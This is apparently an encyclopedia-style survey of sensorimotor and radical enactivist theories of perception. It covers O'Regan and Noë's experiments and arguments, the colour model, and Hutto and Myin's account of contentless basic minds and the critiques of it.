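O'Regan and Noë reply that such pictures contain familiar things, which observers may recognise from a few features. O'Regan and Tatjana Nazir asked observers to learn three unfamiliar symbols that resembled Chinese characters. The symbol disappeared from the screen whenever the observer's eyes moved. Observers needed hundreds of trials to tell the three apart, and then often failed when a symbol appeared only half a degree from where they had learned it. Movement therefore seems important for learning to see something, but the experiment doesn't show that every act of seeing needs it. The theory can allow for seeing in a single glance if the viewer is ready for the changes that movement would bring.

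Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, distinguish two grades of mastery. A system has a sensing capacity if it is attuned to some aspect of its surroundings, as a missile guidance system is to its target. It has a perceptual capacity if it can use its sensing in a broad range of situations and express it in a broad range of behaviour. For example, a person who sees that a tomato is red can point to it, name its colour or decide not to pick it yet. Degenaar and O'Regan accept that there may be no precise line between perceivers and simpler systems.

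### Four kinds of sensorimotor structure

Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, argue that people have used the term "sensorimotor contingency" for several different things. To separate them, they describe an agent and its surroundings by variables that change together. In outline, with a dot for the rate of change, the equations are:

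ė = E(e, p), ṡ = S(e, a), ȧ = A(a, s), ṁ = M(a), ṗ = B(m)

Here *e* is the state of the environment, *p* the position and posture of the body, *s* the state of the sensors, *a* the agent's internal state, such as its neural activity, and *m* its motor commands. The internal state drives the motor commands, which move the body, and its new position changes what reaches the sensors.

The **sensorimotor environment** is the set of all ways in which sensor states can depend on motor states once the equation for *m* is removed, so that movement no longer depends on what the agent senses. This dependence is written f(s, m) = 0 or, in simple cases, s = g(m). If a camera sits on a turntable with a lamp 30 degrees to the right of its zero position, then when the camera points at angle *m*, the lamp appears at s = 30 − m in its view. Each degree of turn moves the lamp one degree the other way (∂s/∂m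 = −1), and this relation holds whatever moves the turntable.

The **sensorimotor habitat** is the set of paths the agent actually takes when its own activity closes the loop between sensing and movement. If a controller always turns the camera towards the lamp, the camera ends up near m = 30 and s = 0 and rarely visits the rest of the line s = 30 − m.

A **sensorimotor coordination** is a reliable pattern within these paths that contributes to a task, such as a steady turn that brings the lamp to the centre. A **sensorimotor strategy** organises coordinations according to some norm, as when an agent prefers a slow, accurate turn to a fast one that overshoots.

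The straight line and most of the other standard examples belong to the sensorimotor environment, which Buhrmann and colleagues point out is the same for all agents with the same bodies in the same surroundings. The sensorimotor environment therefore can't explain the difference between a novice and an expert. Someone who has just put on distorting glasses and someone who has worn the same pair for two weeks share the same one, so any difference in their mastery has to lie in how they move.

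A device that the researcher Charles Lenay built for blind and blindfolded people illustrates the habitat. The user wears a single light sensor on a finger and feels a vibration or hears a beep whenever it points straight at a light. One signal carries no information about distance, but the user can find the distance by swinging the arm while keeping the finger on the light. If α is the angle of the upper arm, β the angle at the elbow and the upper arm is one unit long, a light at distance L satisfies:

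L = sin α − cos α · tan(α + β)

Suppose the light is straight ahead and the user swings the upper arm forward by 45 degrees, starting from straight out to the side. To stay on the light, the user has to open the elbow by 22.5 degrees if the light is one unit away, and by about 43 degrees if it is two units away. The user can perceive the distance only through this relation between the two joints, and only by keeping the light on target.

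### Change blindness and the detail in a scene

O'Regan doubted that the brain builds a detailed picture of the scene. If it did, people should notice when a large part of the scene changes. He suggested that the world instead serves as an "outside memory" that people consult by looking, and this idea led him and his colleagues to run a series of experiments.

In *To See or Not to See* (1997), Ronald Rensink, O'Regan and James Clark showed people a display that alternated between two versions of a photograph that differed in one object. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 80 milliseconds. A change normally produces a flash of movement that draws attention to it, but the blank made the whole screen flicker, which hid this signal. Observers took an average of 4.7 seconds to find changes in parts of the scene of central interest and 10.9 seconds in parts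 of marginal interest. Without the blank, they needed about one second.

In a later experiment, changes occurred while observers blinked, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Even when they were looking within one degree of the change, they missed it more than 40 percent of the time. O'Regan and Noë also cite a flight simulator study in which two of eight experienced commercial pilots landed through another aircraft on the runway. The pilots were using a display that projected flight information onto the windshield, and they were incredulous when they saw the video.

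O'Regan and Noë offer an explanation for why a scene seems complete even if people take in little of it at a time. They compare the scene to a refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. Similarly, a person can see any detail they wonder about with a flick of the eye, so they have the impression of seeing everything.

Later experiments weakened the argument against inner representations. In *Nothing Compares 2 Views* (2004), Stephen Mitroff, Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin found that observers who missed a change could still retain information about both the old object and the new one, but had failed to compare them. Change blindness is therefore no longer good evidence that the brain stores little. O'Regan and Noë's explanation of why a scene seems rich can survive this result, because it depends on access to the world, not on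 memory being empty.

### Wearing glasses that turn the world upside down

Distorting glasses offer a more direct test of whether mastery determines how things look. They change the sensorimotor contingencies, so the wearer has to learn new ones. If seeing consists in exercising mastery, the world should come to look normal as the wearer recovers their skills.

O'Regan and Noë relied on studies from the mid-twentieth century and earlier, in which people wore inverting glasses for days or weeks and the world came to seem normal again. People adapted to some things before others. After 18 days, one man studied by the psychologist Ivo Kohler saw cars driving on the correct side of the road, but their licence plates still looked like mirror writing. O'Regan and Noë argue that this is hard to explain if the brain has one internal picture that is either upright or inverted. If reading and reaching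 are separate skills, people could relearn them at different rates.

In *The Myth of Upright Vision* (1999), David Linden and colleagues repeated the procedure with four people, who wore the glasses for six to ten days. All four quickly regained control of their movements, but none reported that the world looked upright again. A defender of the theory could say that ten days is too short or that the wearers had recovered only some of their skills, and without an independent measure of how much mastery is enough, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

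Aline Bompas and O'Regan did something similar with colour. O'Regan and Noë had predicted that if a patch turned from red to green whenever the eye moved away, people would eventually see the two colours as the same. In *More Evidence for Sensorimotor Adaptation in Color Perception* (2006), Bompas and O'Regan showed observers a red patch on the left and a green patch on the right for about 40 minutes, so that moving the eyes sideways always went with a change of colour. Afterwards, the observers' matches between left and right patches shifted in the predicted direction, but by far less than the complete merging of red and green that O'Regan and Noë had imagined.

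### Seeing through the skin

If vision is a pattern of contingencies, it shouldn't matter which nerves carry the stimulation. The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built devices that turned television camera images into patterns of vibration on the skin, usually of the back or abdomen. The early versions used a grid of at most 20 by 20 vibrators.

Blind users generally could not identify objects when the camera was fixed, but they succeeded when they could move it themselves. With practice, they located objects out in front of them instead of on their skin, though they could still feel the vibrations if they attended to them. A trained user could switch the vibrators from the back to the forehead without learning again. In one incident, someone moved the zoom control and the tactile image suddenly expanded. The startled user threw his head back and raised his arms in front of him, although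 the vibrators were behind him.

O'Regan and Noë think these users see to a degree. The device gives them the contingencies of visual position and size, but not those of colour or binocular depth. Bach-y-Rita was more cautious, because users were disappointed to feel nothing when they examined pictures of people they loved. O'Regan and Noë suggest that emotional responses depend on the sense through which a person formed the attachment.

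The failure with a fixed camera is good evidence that active control helps people to interpret unfamiliar stimulation, but the evidence about what users experienced comes from their own descriptions and a few anecdotes. Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, argue that using such a device does not amount to perceiving through the missing sense. They compare it to reading, in which people learn to get something new from a sense they already have. A fluent reader follows the story without noticing the letters, but reading a description of a sunset is not the same as seeing one. On their account, a user could locate objects in space through the device and still be feeling them rather than seeing them. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would need a test of whether an experience is visual that doesn't just count how many visual contingencies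 the device preserves.

### A mathematical model of colour

Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, applied the theory to colour precisely enough to compare it with data. People in many cultures have names for red, yellow, green and blue, and tend to agree on the best examples of each. They also treat these four as pure hues and others, such as orange, as mixtures. Philipona and O'Regan looked for the reason in how surfaces change light, whereas most researchers had looked in the nervous system or in culture.

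Human colour vision depends on three kinds of receptor, the cones, so three numbers can represent the effect of any light on them. Let **u** be the three cone responses to the light that falls on a surface, and **v** the three responses to the light that the surface reflects. Philipona and O'Regan calculated that, for natural lights, one 3×3 matrix **A** for each surface gives a very accurate approximation:

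**v** = **A** **u**

If someone carries a tomato from sunshine into shade, **u** and **v** both change but **A** stays almost the same. The matrix summarises how the surface transforms light, and a perceiver could learn this contingency by moving things around.

For the great majority of the standard colour samples they studied, the matrix had three real eigenvalues. This means that there are three kinds of variation in the light, each of which the surface scales by its own factor. To use invented numbers, a grey surface might scale all three by 0.5. If the light changes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0.5, 1.5), the reflected light changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.75). A strongly coloured surface might have the factors 0.8, 0.02 and 0.02. The same two lights would produce (0.8, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.8, 0.01, 0.03), which are almost identical. A matrix is singular if at least one factor is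 zero, and this surface's matrix comes close. The surface behaves more simply than the grey one, because only one kind of variation makes much difference to what it reflects.

Philipona and O'Regan calculated an index of how close each colour sample's matrix was to being singular. They compared the index with the World Color Survey, which had recorded how speakers of 110 languages named a standard set of colour samples. People most often named the samples whose matrices were closest to singular. Philipona and O'Regan also used the model to predict which hues people judge to be pure.

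In *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, Johnson and Wright objected that it was unclear what the mathematics implied about actual colour vision, that the index was faulty both mathematically and empirically, and that the comparison with the naming survey lacked quantitative analysis. Philipona and O'Regan answered in *Reply to Johnson and Wright* that their critics had misunderstood the study's purpose, its results and some elementary mathematics. A later version of the model used a simpler index and still fitted a large range of colour data, which weakens the second objection.

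Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015), in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, varied the parts of the model to find out what produced the match. The match held for many kinds of lighting and sensor, including sensors very unlike human cones, and depended mainly on the surfaces themselves. This supports the idea that colour categories reflect regularities in the world, but it gives the perceiver's body a smaller role than the rest of the sensorimotor theory does.

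The model is the strongest evidence that sensorimotor contingencies can predict facts about colour in detail, but it doesn't show that seeing red *consists in* mastering those contingencies. A cognitivist could accept every calculation and still hold that the brain represents the matrix, or something close to it.

### O'Regan's four marks of felt perception

O'Regan and Noë hold that awareness requires a person to use their sensorimotor mastery in thought and planning, and that a person can exercise this mastery without doing so. Their example is a driver who adjusts to the road while talking to a friend and never notices that the car in front is red.

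A person can also be aware of something in this sense without it feeling like perception. Someone can attend to the thought that seven is a prime number, but the thought doesn't have the vivid presence of a red car. In his 2011 book, O'Regan attributes the difference to four features of a person's interaction with the world.

*Richness* is the amount of detail the world supplies, which is far more than anyone can hold in mind. Someone looking at a real street can always find more details in it, long after they would have run out of details to recall from memory.

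*Bodiliness* is the degree to which moving the body changes sensory stimulation. Leaning toward a car makes it loom larger, but leaning doesn't change a thought about the number seven.

*Insubordinateness* means the stimulation is not wholly under the perceiver's control. The car in front may brake no matter what the driver does, whereas the driver can usually call up or dismiss an imagined car.

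*Grabbiness* is the power of a sudden change to attract attention by itself. When the brake lights of the car ahead come on, the driver's eyes go to them. O'Regan and Noë had earlier observed that memory lacks this feature. If someone forgets a Latin noun overnight, nothing alerts them to the loss.

Seeing, hearing and touching have all four marks to a high degree, while remembering and thinking abstractly have little of any of them. The marks also explain why the tomato in the box seems less present than the one on the table, since a change inside the closed box would not attract attention.

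Hunger and pain can seize attention as strongly as any sight, but moving about changes them much less predictably. Pain would therefore have less bodiliness than vision, though it hardly seems less felt. An advocate can reply that the marks measure how strongly an experience seems to present something outside the person, not how intense it is. They would then be a good account of *perceptual* presence but a weaker account of feeling in general.

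### Whether the explanatory gap closes

The "explanatory gap" is the difficulty of seeing why any physical process should feel like something. A critic can raise O'Regan and Noë's complaint about brain rhythms against their own theory, because a skill is as physical as a brain rhythm.

O'Regan and Noë answer that there is no gap to close. They think there seems to be one because people treat the feel of an experience as a separate thing, a *quale*, that occurs inside the perceiver and needs a cause. They compare it with the feeling of driving a Porsche. A driver describing that feeling will mention how the car accelerates when they press the pedal and how it handles on a bend. Once these skills have been explained, no further Porsche feeling remains to be explained. They say the same of red. It seems to be a simple and constant presence because people overlook how varied the activity of seeing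 is, and because the colour is there whenever they check. O'Regan and Noë accept that experience has a qualitative character, but deny that this character is an inner object or state.

The comparison begs the question, though, because driving a Porsche already involves experiences such as seeing, hearing and feeling the seat press against one's back. A driver can combine these into the feel of the car, but an explanation of the experience of red can't rely on the perceiver already having experiences of the relevant kind.

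*Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness* (Silverman, 2017) uses a distinction from Hurley and Noë to show how much the theory can explain. The comparative problem is to explain why an experience has one character rather than another, and the absolute problem is to explain why there is any experience at all. Sensorimotor contingencies are well suited to the comparative problem. Researchers can map how similar people judge colours to be, and could in principle map how similar the contingencies for those colours are. If the two maps match, red's place in the map of contingencies explains its place in the map of colours.

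One objection is that someone might see all the colours reversed, with every similarity preserved, and the maps would still match. Silverman thinks the psychologist Stephen Palmer has answered this by showing that the map of colours is not symmetrical, so a reversal would change the judgments. Palmer also pointed out that every colour might look uniformly darker without changing the map. Silverman replies with a proposal by the philosopher Philip Pettit, which Noë also accepts, that experiencing a colour is just experiencing one's ability to tell it apart from others. If so, colours could not look different while all these abilities stayed the same. Someone who thinks that an experience involves more than an ability will reject this proposal.

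O'Regan concedes that mastery of contingencies doesn't solve the absolute problem, since the inattentive driver has it without being conscious of the road. To solve it, he adds cognitive access, the ability to think about what one perceives and communicate it. The philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers distinguish this access from felt experience, and think that a system could have access without experience. O'Regan and Noë reject the distinction. Access explains why the driver notices the car at one moment and not at another, but not why noticing feels like anything. The reply therefore persuades only someone who already doubts that there is a felt quality beyond what a perceiver can do.

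### How far O'Regan and Noë extend the theory

O'Regan holds that skill and cognitive access are enough to account for what it is to be conscious of something. Degenaar and O'Regan defend the part of this view that concerns perception. They argue that an account that appeals only to perceptual capacities and their expression in behaviour assumes less than the autopoietic one, so enactivists should prefer it unless it proves to leave something out.

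Degenaar and O'Regan accept that living organisation greatly influences human perception. An animal's need to save energy limits how it moves, and so limits which contingencies it can learn. Someone who never moved their eyes would not become attuned to the effects of eye movements. Degenaar and O'Regan regard such influences only as enabling conditions. They also point out that nobody would doubt that an otherwise exact copy of a conscious person was conscious just because its toenails did not grow. Not every living process is therefore relevant to consciousness, and supporters of the autopoietic strand have to explain why metabolism is different from toenail growth.

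According to Silverman, Noë argued in *Action in Perception* that perception and consciousness require biological interactions. Sensorimotor contingencies would then explain how a living perceiver's experiences differ from one another, but they would not be enough to make a lifeless thing perceive.

On O'Regan's view, a robot with the right skills and enough cognitive access could be conscious without being alive, and he has argued that such a robot would feel. On Noë's view, a machine might exploit every visual contingency that a person does and still see nothing, because it lacked the biological basis needed for perception.

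## Radical enactivism and basic minds without content

Noë and O'Regan disagree about whether a perceiver has to be alive, but both explain perception by what the perceiver has mastered. Daniel Hutto thought the idea of mastery brought back the inner rules that enactivists had set out to avoid. He and Erik Myin later argued that the simplest minds have no content, so their states cannot be true or false, accurate or inaccurate.

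Hutto and Myin accept that content is real. In a 2018 blog post about *Evolving Enactivism*, they distinguish basic cognition, in which a creature deals with the things around it, from content-involving cognition, in which someone makes a claim about how things are. A frog that snaps at a passing fly engages only in basic cognition. A person who says there is a fly on the table makes a claim that could be wrong, but still relies on basic cognition to swat the fly.

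### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin are naturalists, so they want to explain the mind using only things whose scientific standing is secure. The hard problem of content is to explain, within that limit, how any state comes to represent the world as being a certain way.

Many philosophers begin with information as the natural sciences understand it, where one thing carries information about another if the two reliably vary together. *Radicalizing Enactivism* (Froese 2014), a critical notice of Hutto and Myin's first book, gives the example of tree rings. If a tree adds one ring every year, a forester can work out its age by counting them. But if a summer drought once interrupted the growth of a 40-year-old tree, so that it formed two rings in one year, a forester who counts 41 rings and concludes that the tree is 41 years old is mistaken. The forester's belief is false, but the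 rings can't be true or false because they are not a claim about the tree's age.

Hutto also points out that covariance runs in both directions. The tree's age carries information about the number of rings just as the rings carry information about its age, but nobody thinks the age represents the rings. Structural similarity doesn't solve the problem either. The sequence of wide and narrow rings may match the sequence of wet and dry summers, but two sequences can match without either representing the other.

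Hutto and Myin conclude that the light, sound and chemicals that reach an organism contain no ready-made content for the brain to pick up and process. Anyone who explains perception as information processing therefore has to say where the content comes from.

### Targets without truth conditions

They consider teleosemantics the most promising answer. On this theory, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan did much to develop, what a state represents depends on what natural selection shaped it to do. Hearts are for pumping blood because ancestral hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that stops pumping fails at its function whether or not anyone notices. Evolution therefore seems to supply a standard of success and failure that tree rings lack.

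Ward and colleagues use an example about predators to explain why this standard may not be enough. Suppose monkeys have a mechanism that detects nearby tigers and makes them run, and that it spread because it saved their ancestors. Its content would be something like "Tiger; flee!" But if every striped predator in the ancestors' forest was a tiger, "striped predator" fits the history equally well, because the same monkeys survived the same encounters under either description.

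The choice between "tiger" and "striped predator" matters to a theory of content because the two descriptions have different truth conditions. If a monkey runs from a striped predator of another species, a state that meant "tiger" would be false and one that meant "striped predator" would be true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the same difficulty about the frog, whose state might represent a fly, a small dark moving thing or food.

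Goode and Griffiths treat such descriptions as complementary and include them all in the content. Hutto and Myin reply that content of this kind would not cause anything. The success of ancestral frogs can explain why frogs snap at flies, but not how a frog's tongue reaches one today. They add that even if biologists can assign content to the frog's state, they don't need to, because the frog's sensitivity to its surroundings and the history behind that sensitivity already explain what it does.

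Hutto and Myin therefore keep the idea that selection determines what a response is for, but drop the claim that it determines what would make a state true. They call their theory teleosemiotics and the directedness it describes Ur-intentionality, from the German prefix for something original or primitive. The frog's response has a target because of what ancestral frogs caught by responding in that way. If the frog swallows a lead pellet, its response has failed to do what selection shaped it to do, but on their view the frog has made no false judgment, because it never judged the pellet to be a fly.

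The monkey's flight likewise targets the animals that threatened its ancestors. "Tiger" and "striped predator" are two ways people pick out those animals, and nothing about the monkey has to favour either. The history may not settle whether running from the newcomer counts as a success or a misfire. A response can still have a target with vague limits, but a theory of content fails at its main task if it cannot determine whether a state is true.

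Hutto and Myin deny that the frog must be just a stimulus-response mechanism if it lacks content. Following Fermín Fulda's work on bacteria, they argue that a living, adaptive agent can vary what it does without representing the things it deals with. They also allow that things can look or feel a certain way to a creature that has no content.

### Whether a songbird stores a representation

The neuroscientist Eric Thomson, commenting on Hutto and Myin's post, offered a harder case than the frog. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may then go months without singing. Its first attempts are poor but gradually come to match the song it heard. If the bird is deaf by the time it starts singing, it never learns the song properly. Researchers have also found neurons that respond to a recording of the adult's song when the bird isn't singing. Thomson argued that the bird must have stored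 a representation of the song, because its brain corrects its singing by measuring how much it differs from the stored song. He compared the stored song to a map of New York City, which can be more or less accurate.

Myin replied that hearing the adult changed the connections in the young bird's brain, and that these changes later affected how it learned to sing. In his view, calling the changes stored information adds nothing to the explanation. He described the case as one of "specificity without specification", a phrase he credited to Ludger van Dijk. Similarly, someone can file a blank key by trial and error until it opens a lock, although the lock contains no description of the right key.

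Thomson answered that reliable covariation *is* information, and that an inner structure qualifies as a representation if it covaries with something and has the function of guiding behaviour.

The songbird is more difficult for Myin than the frog because its template can be a good or bad copy of an adult's song. If the young bird heard the adult over the noise of a waterfall and learned a distorted song, most people would call its template inaccurate. Myin could say instead that the bird's learning had gone wrong by biological standards. But both descriptions would fit the same neurons and the same singing, so neuroscientists would have little reason to give up the word "representation". The case weakens the claim that talk of content adds nothing to the explanation, though it doesn't show that the bird has states that are true or false in the way statements are.

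### How shared practices add content

Hutto and Myin still have to explain how humans came to have content. They attribute it to shared practices, above all language, that arose in human history and that each child has to master. In another blog post, they adopt the philosopher Huw Price's idea that language users hold themselves to standards beyond themselves. For example, a child who calls every large striped animal a tiger will hear from others that some are zebras. Eventually the child can ask whether an animal is *really* a tiger, and accept that the answer doesn't depend on how they are inclined to respond. The distinction between "tiger" and "striped predator", which didn't matter to the monkeys, now affects which remarks are correct.

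This account would be circular if directedness towards things required content. Taking part in a social practice requires cognition, and cognition requires directedness, so people would need content before they could acquire it. Hutto and Myin deny that directedness requires content. If Ur-intentionality exists, creatures without content can already attend to the same objects, copy one another and react to one another's mistakes.

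Critics have also argued that the hard problem of content applies to Hutto and Myin's own account. If covariance and biological function cannot produce content, they argue, neither can social practices, because the creatures that take part in them have only covariance and function to work with. Hutto and Myin answer that the problem is insoluble only for people who restrict themselves to covariance and function. They favour a "relaxed naturalism" that also draws on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences, without requiring that the findings of those sciences reduce to physics or biology.

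This answer is consistent but makes their position less simple. If anthropologists' talk of people correcting one another is scientifically respectable, a critic may ask why neuroscientists' talk of representations is not. Hutto and Myin can reply that correction in a community, unlike the firing of neurons, shows how a standard of truth could arise. But they call their own account of how it arose a sketch, so for now they have shown only that a social explanation of content is possible.

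Other critics object to the sharp division between minds with content and minds without it, which seems to leave a gap in evolution. Hutto and Satne, in *Continuity skepticism in doubt*, outline how content could have arisen without a gap. Hutto and Myin say that their story contains "kinks" but no breaks, because new practices gave people new abilities without changing the underlying character of cognition. Moyal-Sharrock (2019), in *From Deed to Word*, objects even to the kinks. She argues that practices involving content are a further extension of action, and so don't make human minds different in kind. *Keeping cognition kinky* replies from the radical side that full-fledged thought and speech need a special explanation, not just a story about existing abilities becoming more elaborate.

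The philosopher Carl Sachs, who is broadly sympathetic, has a different worry. He compares the two kinds of cognition to chessboxing, a sport that alternates rounds of chess and boxing. Someone who sees that a tomato is ripe seems to be doing one thing, rather than alternating between contentless seeing and contentful judging, so Hutto and Myin need to explain how the two capacities combine.

### Hutto's objection to sensorimotor mastery

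Radical enactivism's dispute with sensorimotor enactivism predates the hard problem of content. In *Knowing what?*, Hutto (2005) accepted O'Regan and Noë's idea that the senses differ because movement changes stimulation differently in each, but he disputed the claim that perceivers need *knowledge* of these changes.

He relied on Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. People can tie their shoelaces without being able to state any rules for it. Ryle argued that skill cannot generally consist in following rules, because a person would also have to know how and when to apply each rule, and if that took further rules, there would be no end to them. O'Regan and Noë say that they mean knowing how. Yet they also write, for instance, that if the image on the retina did not smear when the eyes jumped, the brain would have to assume that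 the observer was hallucinating or dreaming, and an assumption has content because it can be false.

Hutto then considers whether "mastery" might mean only that a system responds reliably. A falling rock accelerates in accordance with the law of gravity, but nobody says that it has mastered the law. O'Regan and Noë credit even a faulty missile guidance system with a kind of "ineffectual mastery" of its sensorimotor contingencies. Hutto asks why it doesn't instead have perfect mastery of the contingencies it actually follows. It is faulty only because its designers wanted it to do something else. In living things, biological function can set the standard for failure, so we can say that lungs are failing without crediting them with knowledge of how to breathe.

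Hutto also does not think the knowledge belongs to the person as a whole. People know how to look to the left, but they don't know how to make an image slide across their retinas, and many have never heard of a retina. He further objects that if seeing consists in having the right expectations, a person with the wrong ones should see nothing, which is implausible. If such a person merely sees differently, it seems people can see without mastery, and the notion of mastery explains nothing. Hutto would keep only the claim that seeing is an activity by which one explores the world.

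Part of this criticism applies to O'Regan and Noë's wording more than to their theory. Buhrmann and colleagues describe sensorimotor contingencies with equations that link body, sensors and surroundings, and a perceiver whose activity fits the equations doesn't have to know them. Froese agrees with Hutto's complaint and recommends this approach as a way to avoid the problem. The dilemma about wrong expectations is also less damaging than it looks, because mastery can come in degrees and still be necessary. For example, a person can play chess badly, but not without some grasp of how the pieces move.

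The sensorimotor theory needs to explain why a practised wearer of distorting glasses might see differently from a beginner, and Hutto's reduced claim doesn't explain this. Hutto and Myin can attribute any difference to each person's history. Myin and Jan Degenaar, for example, explain visual imagery and dreams by attunement to past interactions with the world. Once sensorimotor theorists remove any suggestion of inner rules from "mastery", it seems to differ little from this attunement.

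### Hutto and Myin's objection to sense-making

Hutto was at first more favourable towards the autopoietic strand. Hutto (2011), in *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life*, argued that theories of mental representation were moving closer to Thompson's enactivism, and gave reasons for following Thompson. One attraction was that Thompson's approach avoids a circle in teleosemantics. For selection to favour creatures that use content, the content must already exist, but according to teleosemantics it exists only after selection has given something the function of representing. On Thompson's account, organisms create meaning through their own activity, so they do not need to find it in the world before they can use it.

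By 2013, Hutto and Myin had given up both the idea that basic minds consume meaning and the idea that they create it. They granted that a bacterium's surroundings matter to its survival and that it responds selectively to them. But they thought words such as "meaning" caused confusion here, and preferred to speak of "informationally sensitive responses to natural signs". If "sense" in "sense-making" implies a way of taking the world to be, enactivists have brought back the content they reject. Otherwise, they need to say what the word adds.

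De Jesus, in *Autopoietic enactivism, phenomenology and the deep continuity between life and mind*, also reports the charge that autopoietic enactivists are too liberal about what counts as cognition. The difference between the two strands on this point is now hard to see, because Hutto and Myin extend basic cognition to bacteria and plants in their 2018 post. They still disagree with Thompson about how to describe what a bacterium does, but they agree that it is cognitive.

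Froese replies that the more austere description depends on ideas that Hutto and Myin don't explain. They say that basic minds consist in an organism's interest-driven ways of interacting with the world, but they don't say what makes something an organism or gives it interests, which autopoietic enactivists try to explain. Froese also criticises their "Equal Partner Principle", according to which the brain's contribution to basic mental activity has no priority over the environment's. He objects that people always perceive from the standpoint of their own bodies and never from that of the environment. Hutto and Myin could answer that body and environment may both be parts of an activity even if only the body has a point of view. They would still need to explain how the body comes to have one, and natural selection alone doesn't seem to explain this, since it also shapes things without a point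 of view, such as kidneys.

Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, defends sense-making against the objection that it brings in content that could be true or false. Phenomenologists use "sense" to mean the significance that things have for someone in experience, before any statement about them. To a tired walker, a flat rock looks like a place to sit, even if the walker never forms the thought that it is one. Sense of this kind isn't true or false, so the objection doesn't apply.

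Hutto and Myin accept that perceivers experience things under aspects, but Kee argues that the disagreement is still more than verbal, citing the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's observations of a chimpanzee called Tschego. After repeatedly failing to reach a banana on the far side of some bars, Tschego sat down. Her eyes wandered to a small tree lying behind her, and she suddenly broke off a branch and pulled the banana in. On Kee's interpretation, she came to see the tree differently, as something to reach with. That goes beyond being "set up to be set off" by features of the world, which is how Hutto and Myin describe basic minds. According to Kee, Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld also doubt that such minds could match the flexibility of animal behaviour.

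The example of the chimpanzee Tschego shows that Hutto and Myin need a richer account of basic minds than the frog example suggests. It doesn't show that they have to bring back content, since Kee's description doesn't attribute to Tschego a statement that could be true or false. Hutto and Myin already allow that basic cognition can involve complex sensitivity to things distant in time, but they would have to explain how such sensitivity produces a new use for a familiar object.

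Kee sees a deeper disagreement over naturalism, and adapts Carl Hempel's dilemma for physicalism. If Hutto and Myin's naturalism means accepting only what present-day science recognises, it is false, because no existing scientific theory accounts for everything in nature, and consciousness is especially hard to explain. If it means accepting whatever some future science recognises, it is empty, since nobody knows what that will include. Thompson, by contrast, thinks that science depends on experience and may have to change its idea of nature to accommodate it.

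A naturalist can avoid the dilemma by treating naturalism as a working rule that theorists should not rely on anything current science gives no reason to accept. This rule doesn't imply that current science is complete. But Kee's criticism still applies to the uneven way Hutto and Myin use their naturalism. They limit information in basic minds to covariance, while allowing a much wider range of resources when they explain language.

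Kee accepts part of the radical enactivists' complaint. Phenomenologists developed their descriptions for beings that have experiences, but Thompson and others apply them to bacteria while doubting or denying that bacteria feel anything. Things can go better or worse for a bacterium without its having a perspective in the phenomenological sense. Kee proposes to limit sense-making to sentient animals and to study it by starting with the animals most like humans. This would remove much of the confusion that Hutto and Myin complain about, but it would mean giving up the autopoietic claim that every living cell makes sense of its world.

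### Whether Ur-intentionality is in the eye of the observer

Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, think Hutto and Myin should have gone further. Hutto argues that people project human beliefs onto animals, and Abramova and Villalobos argue that people also project directedness, even when it has no content. They examine two features meant to characterise Ur-intentionality, specificity and directedness.

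Specificity means that an organism responds to some things and not others, but water also mixes with wine and not with oil. Water and wine lose their identities when they mix, so a defender might add that the system must survive the interaction. But an iron bowl that rusts in moist air reacts selectively and remains a bowl. The defender might then require the system to maintain itself through its own activity. Stars do this, because their reactions produce the conditions for further reactions. Abramova and Villalobos conclude that Hutto and his colleagues must either count stars as having Ur-intentionality or give a principled reason to exclude them.

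On directedness, Abramova and Villalobos follow the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who noted that a pendulum returns to its centre from any release point, as if it were seeking the centre. Animals seem more purposeful because they keep many interdependent quantities stable at once, such as temperature, blood pressure and hydration. They also have second-order feedback, in which one regulating mechanism adjusts another. When a dog is dehydrated, this feedback keeps changing its behaviour until something it does, such as drinking from its bowl, restores the balance. Ashby's Homeostat, an electromagnetic device, also had second-order feedback. Unlike the Homeostat, an animal falls apart without a constant exchange of matter and energy with its surroundings, so it looks even more as if it were struggling to survive.

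Abramova and Villalobos hold that purposes belong to the observer's description, not to the dog that walks to its bowl. They accept that it is natural to say that the dog walks there *in order to* drink. But it is also natural to say that the sun moves across the sky, and astronomers don't explain the length of the day by the sun moving round the earth.

Hutto and Myin's best reply appeals to evolutionary history. Frogs behave as they do because earlier frogs survived and reproduced by behaving that way, which isn't true of stars or pendulums. Most of Abramova and Villalobos's comparisons concern how a system works now, so they don't show that a distinction based on ancestry is arbitrary.

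The appeal to history is less effective against the charge of projection. Natural selection consists of some organisms leaving more offspring than others, and a sceptic about purposes can describe it without saying that any response was *for* anything. Hutto and Myin therefore need biological functions to be real, so that hearts are for pumping blood whether or not anyone describes them that way. Many biologists and philosophers accept this. Someone who doesn't will regard Ur-intentionality as another useful way of talking, as Abramova and Villalobos do.

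### What the view implies about life and mind

As Ward and colleagues point out, radical enactivists aren't committed to strong life–mind continuity. Hutto and Myin model basic minds on the activities of living things, but they don't think human thought is an enriched form of what a cell does. In their account of the origins of content, people answer to standards of truth because they belong to communities with certain practices, and a cell's organisation contains nothing like this. They accept evolutionary continuity, in that each stage developed from earlier ones by natural means, but not psychological continuity between basic minds and minds with content.

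Their view also gives a different reason for attributing a mind to a bacterium. Autopoietic enactivists look at how the bacterium maintains itself now, whereas Hutto and Myin look at how its responses came about. The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the laboratory-made cell. If it regulated itself and swam towards sugar, it would be a sense-maker on the autopoietic view. But it would have no ancestors whose success had given its swimming a target, so on Hutto and Myin's view it would be alive but would at first lack Ur-intentionality, and therefore a basic mind, however closely it resembled a natural bacterium.

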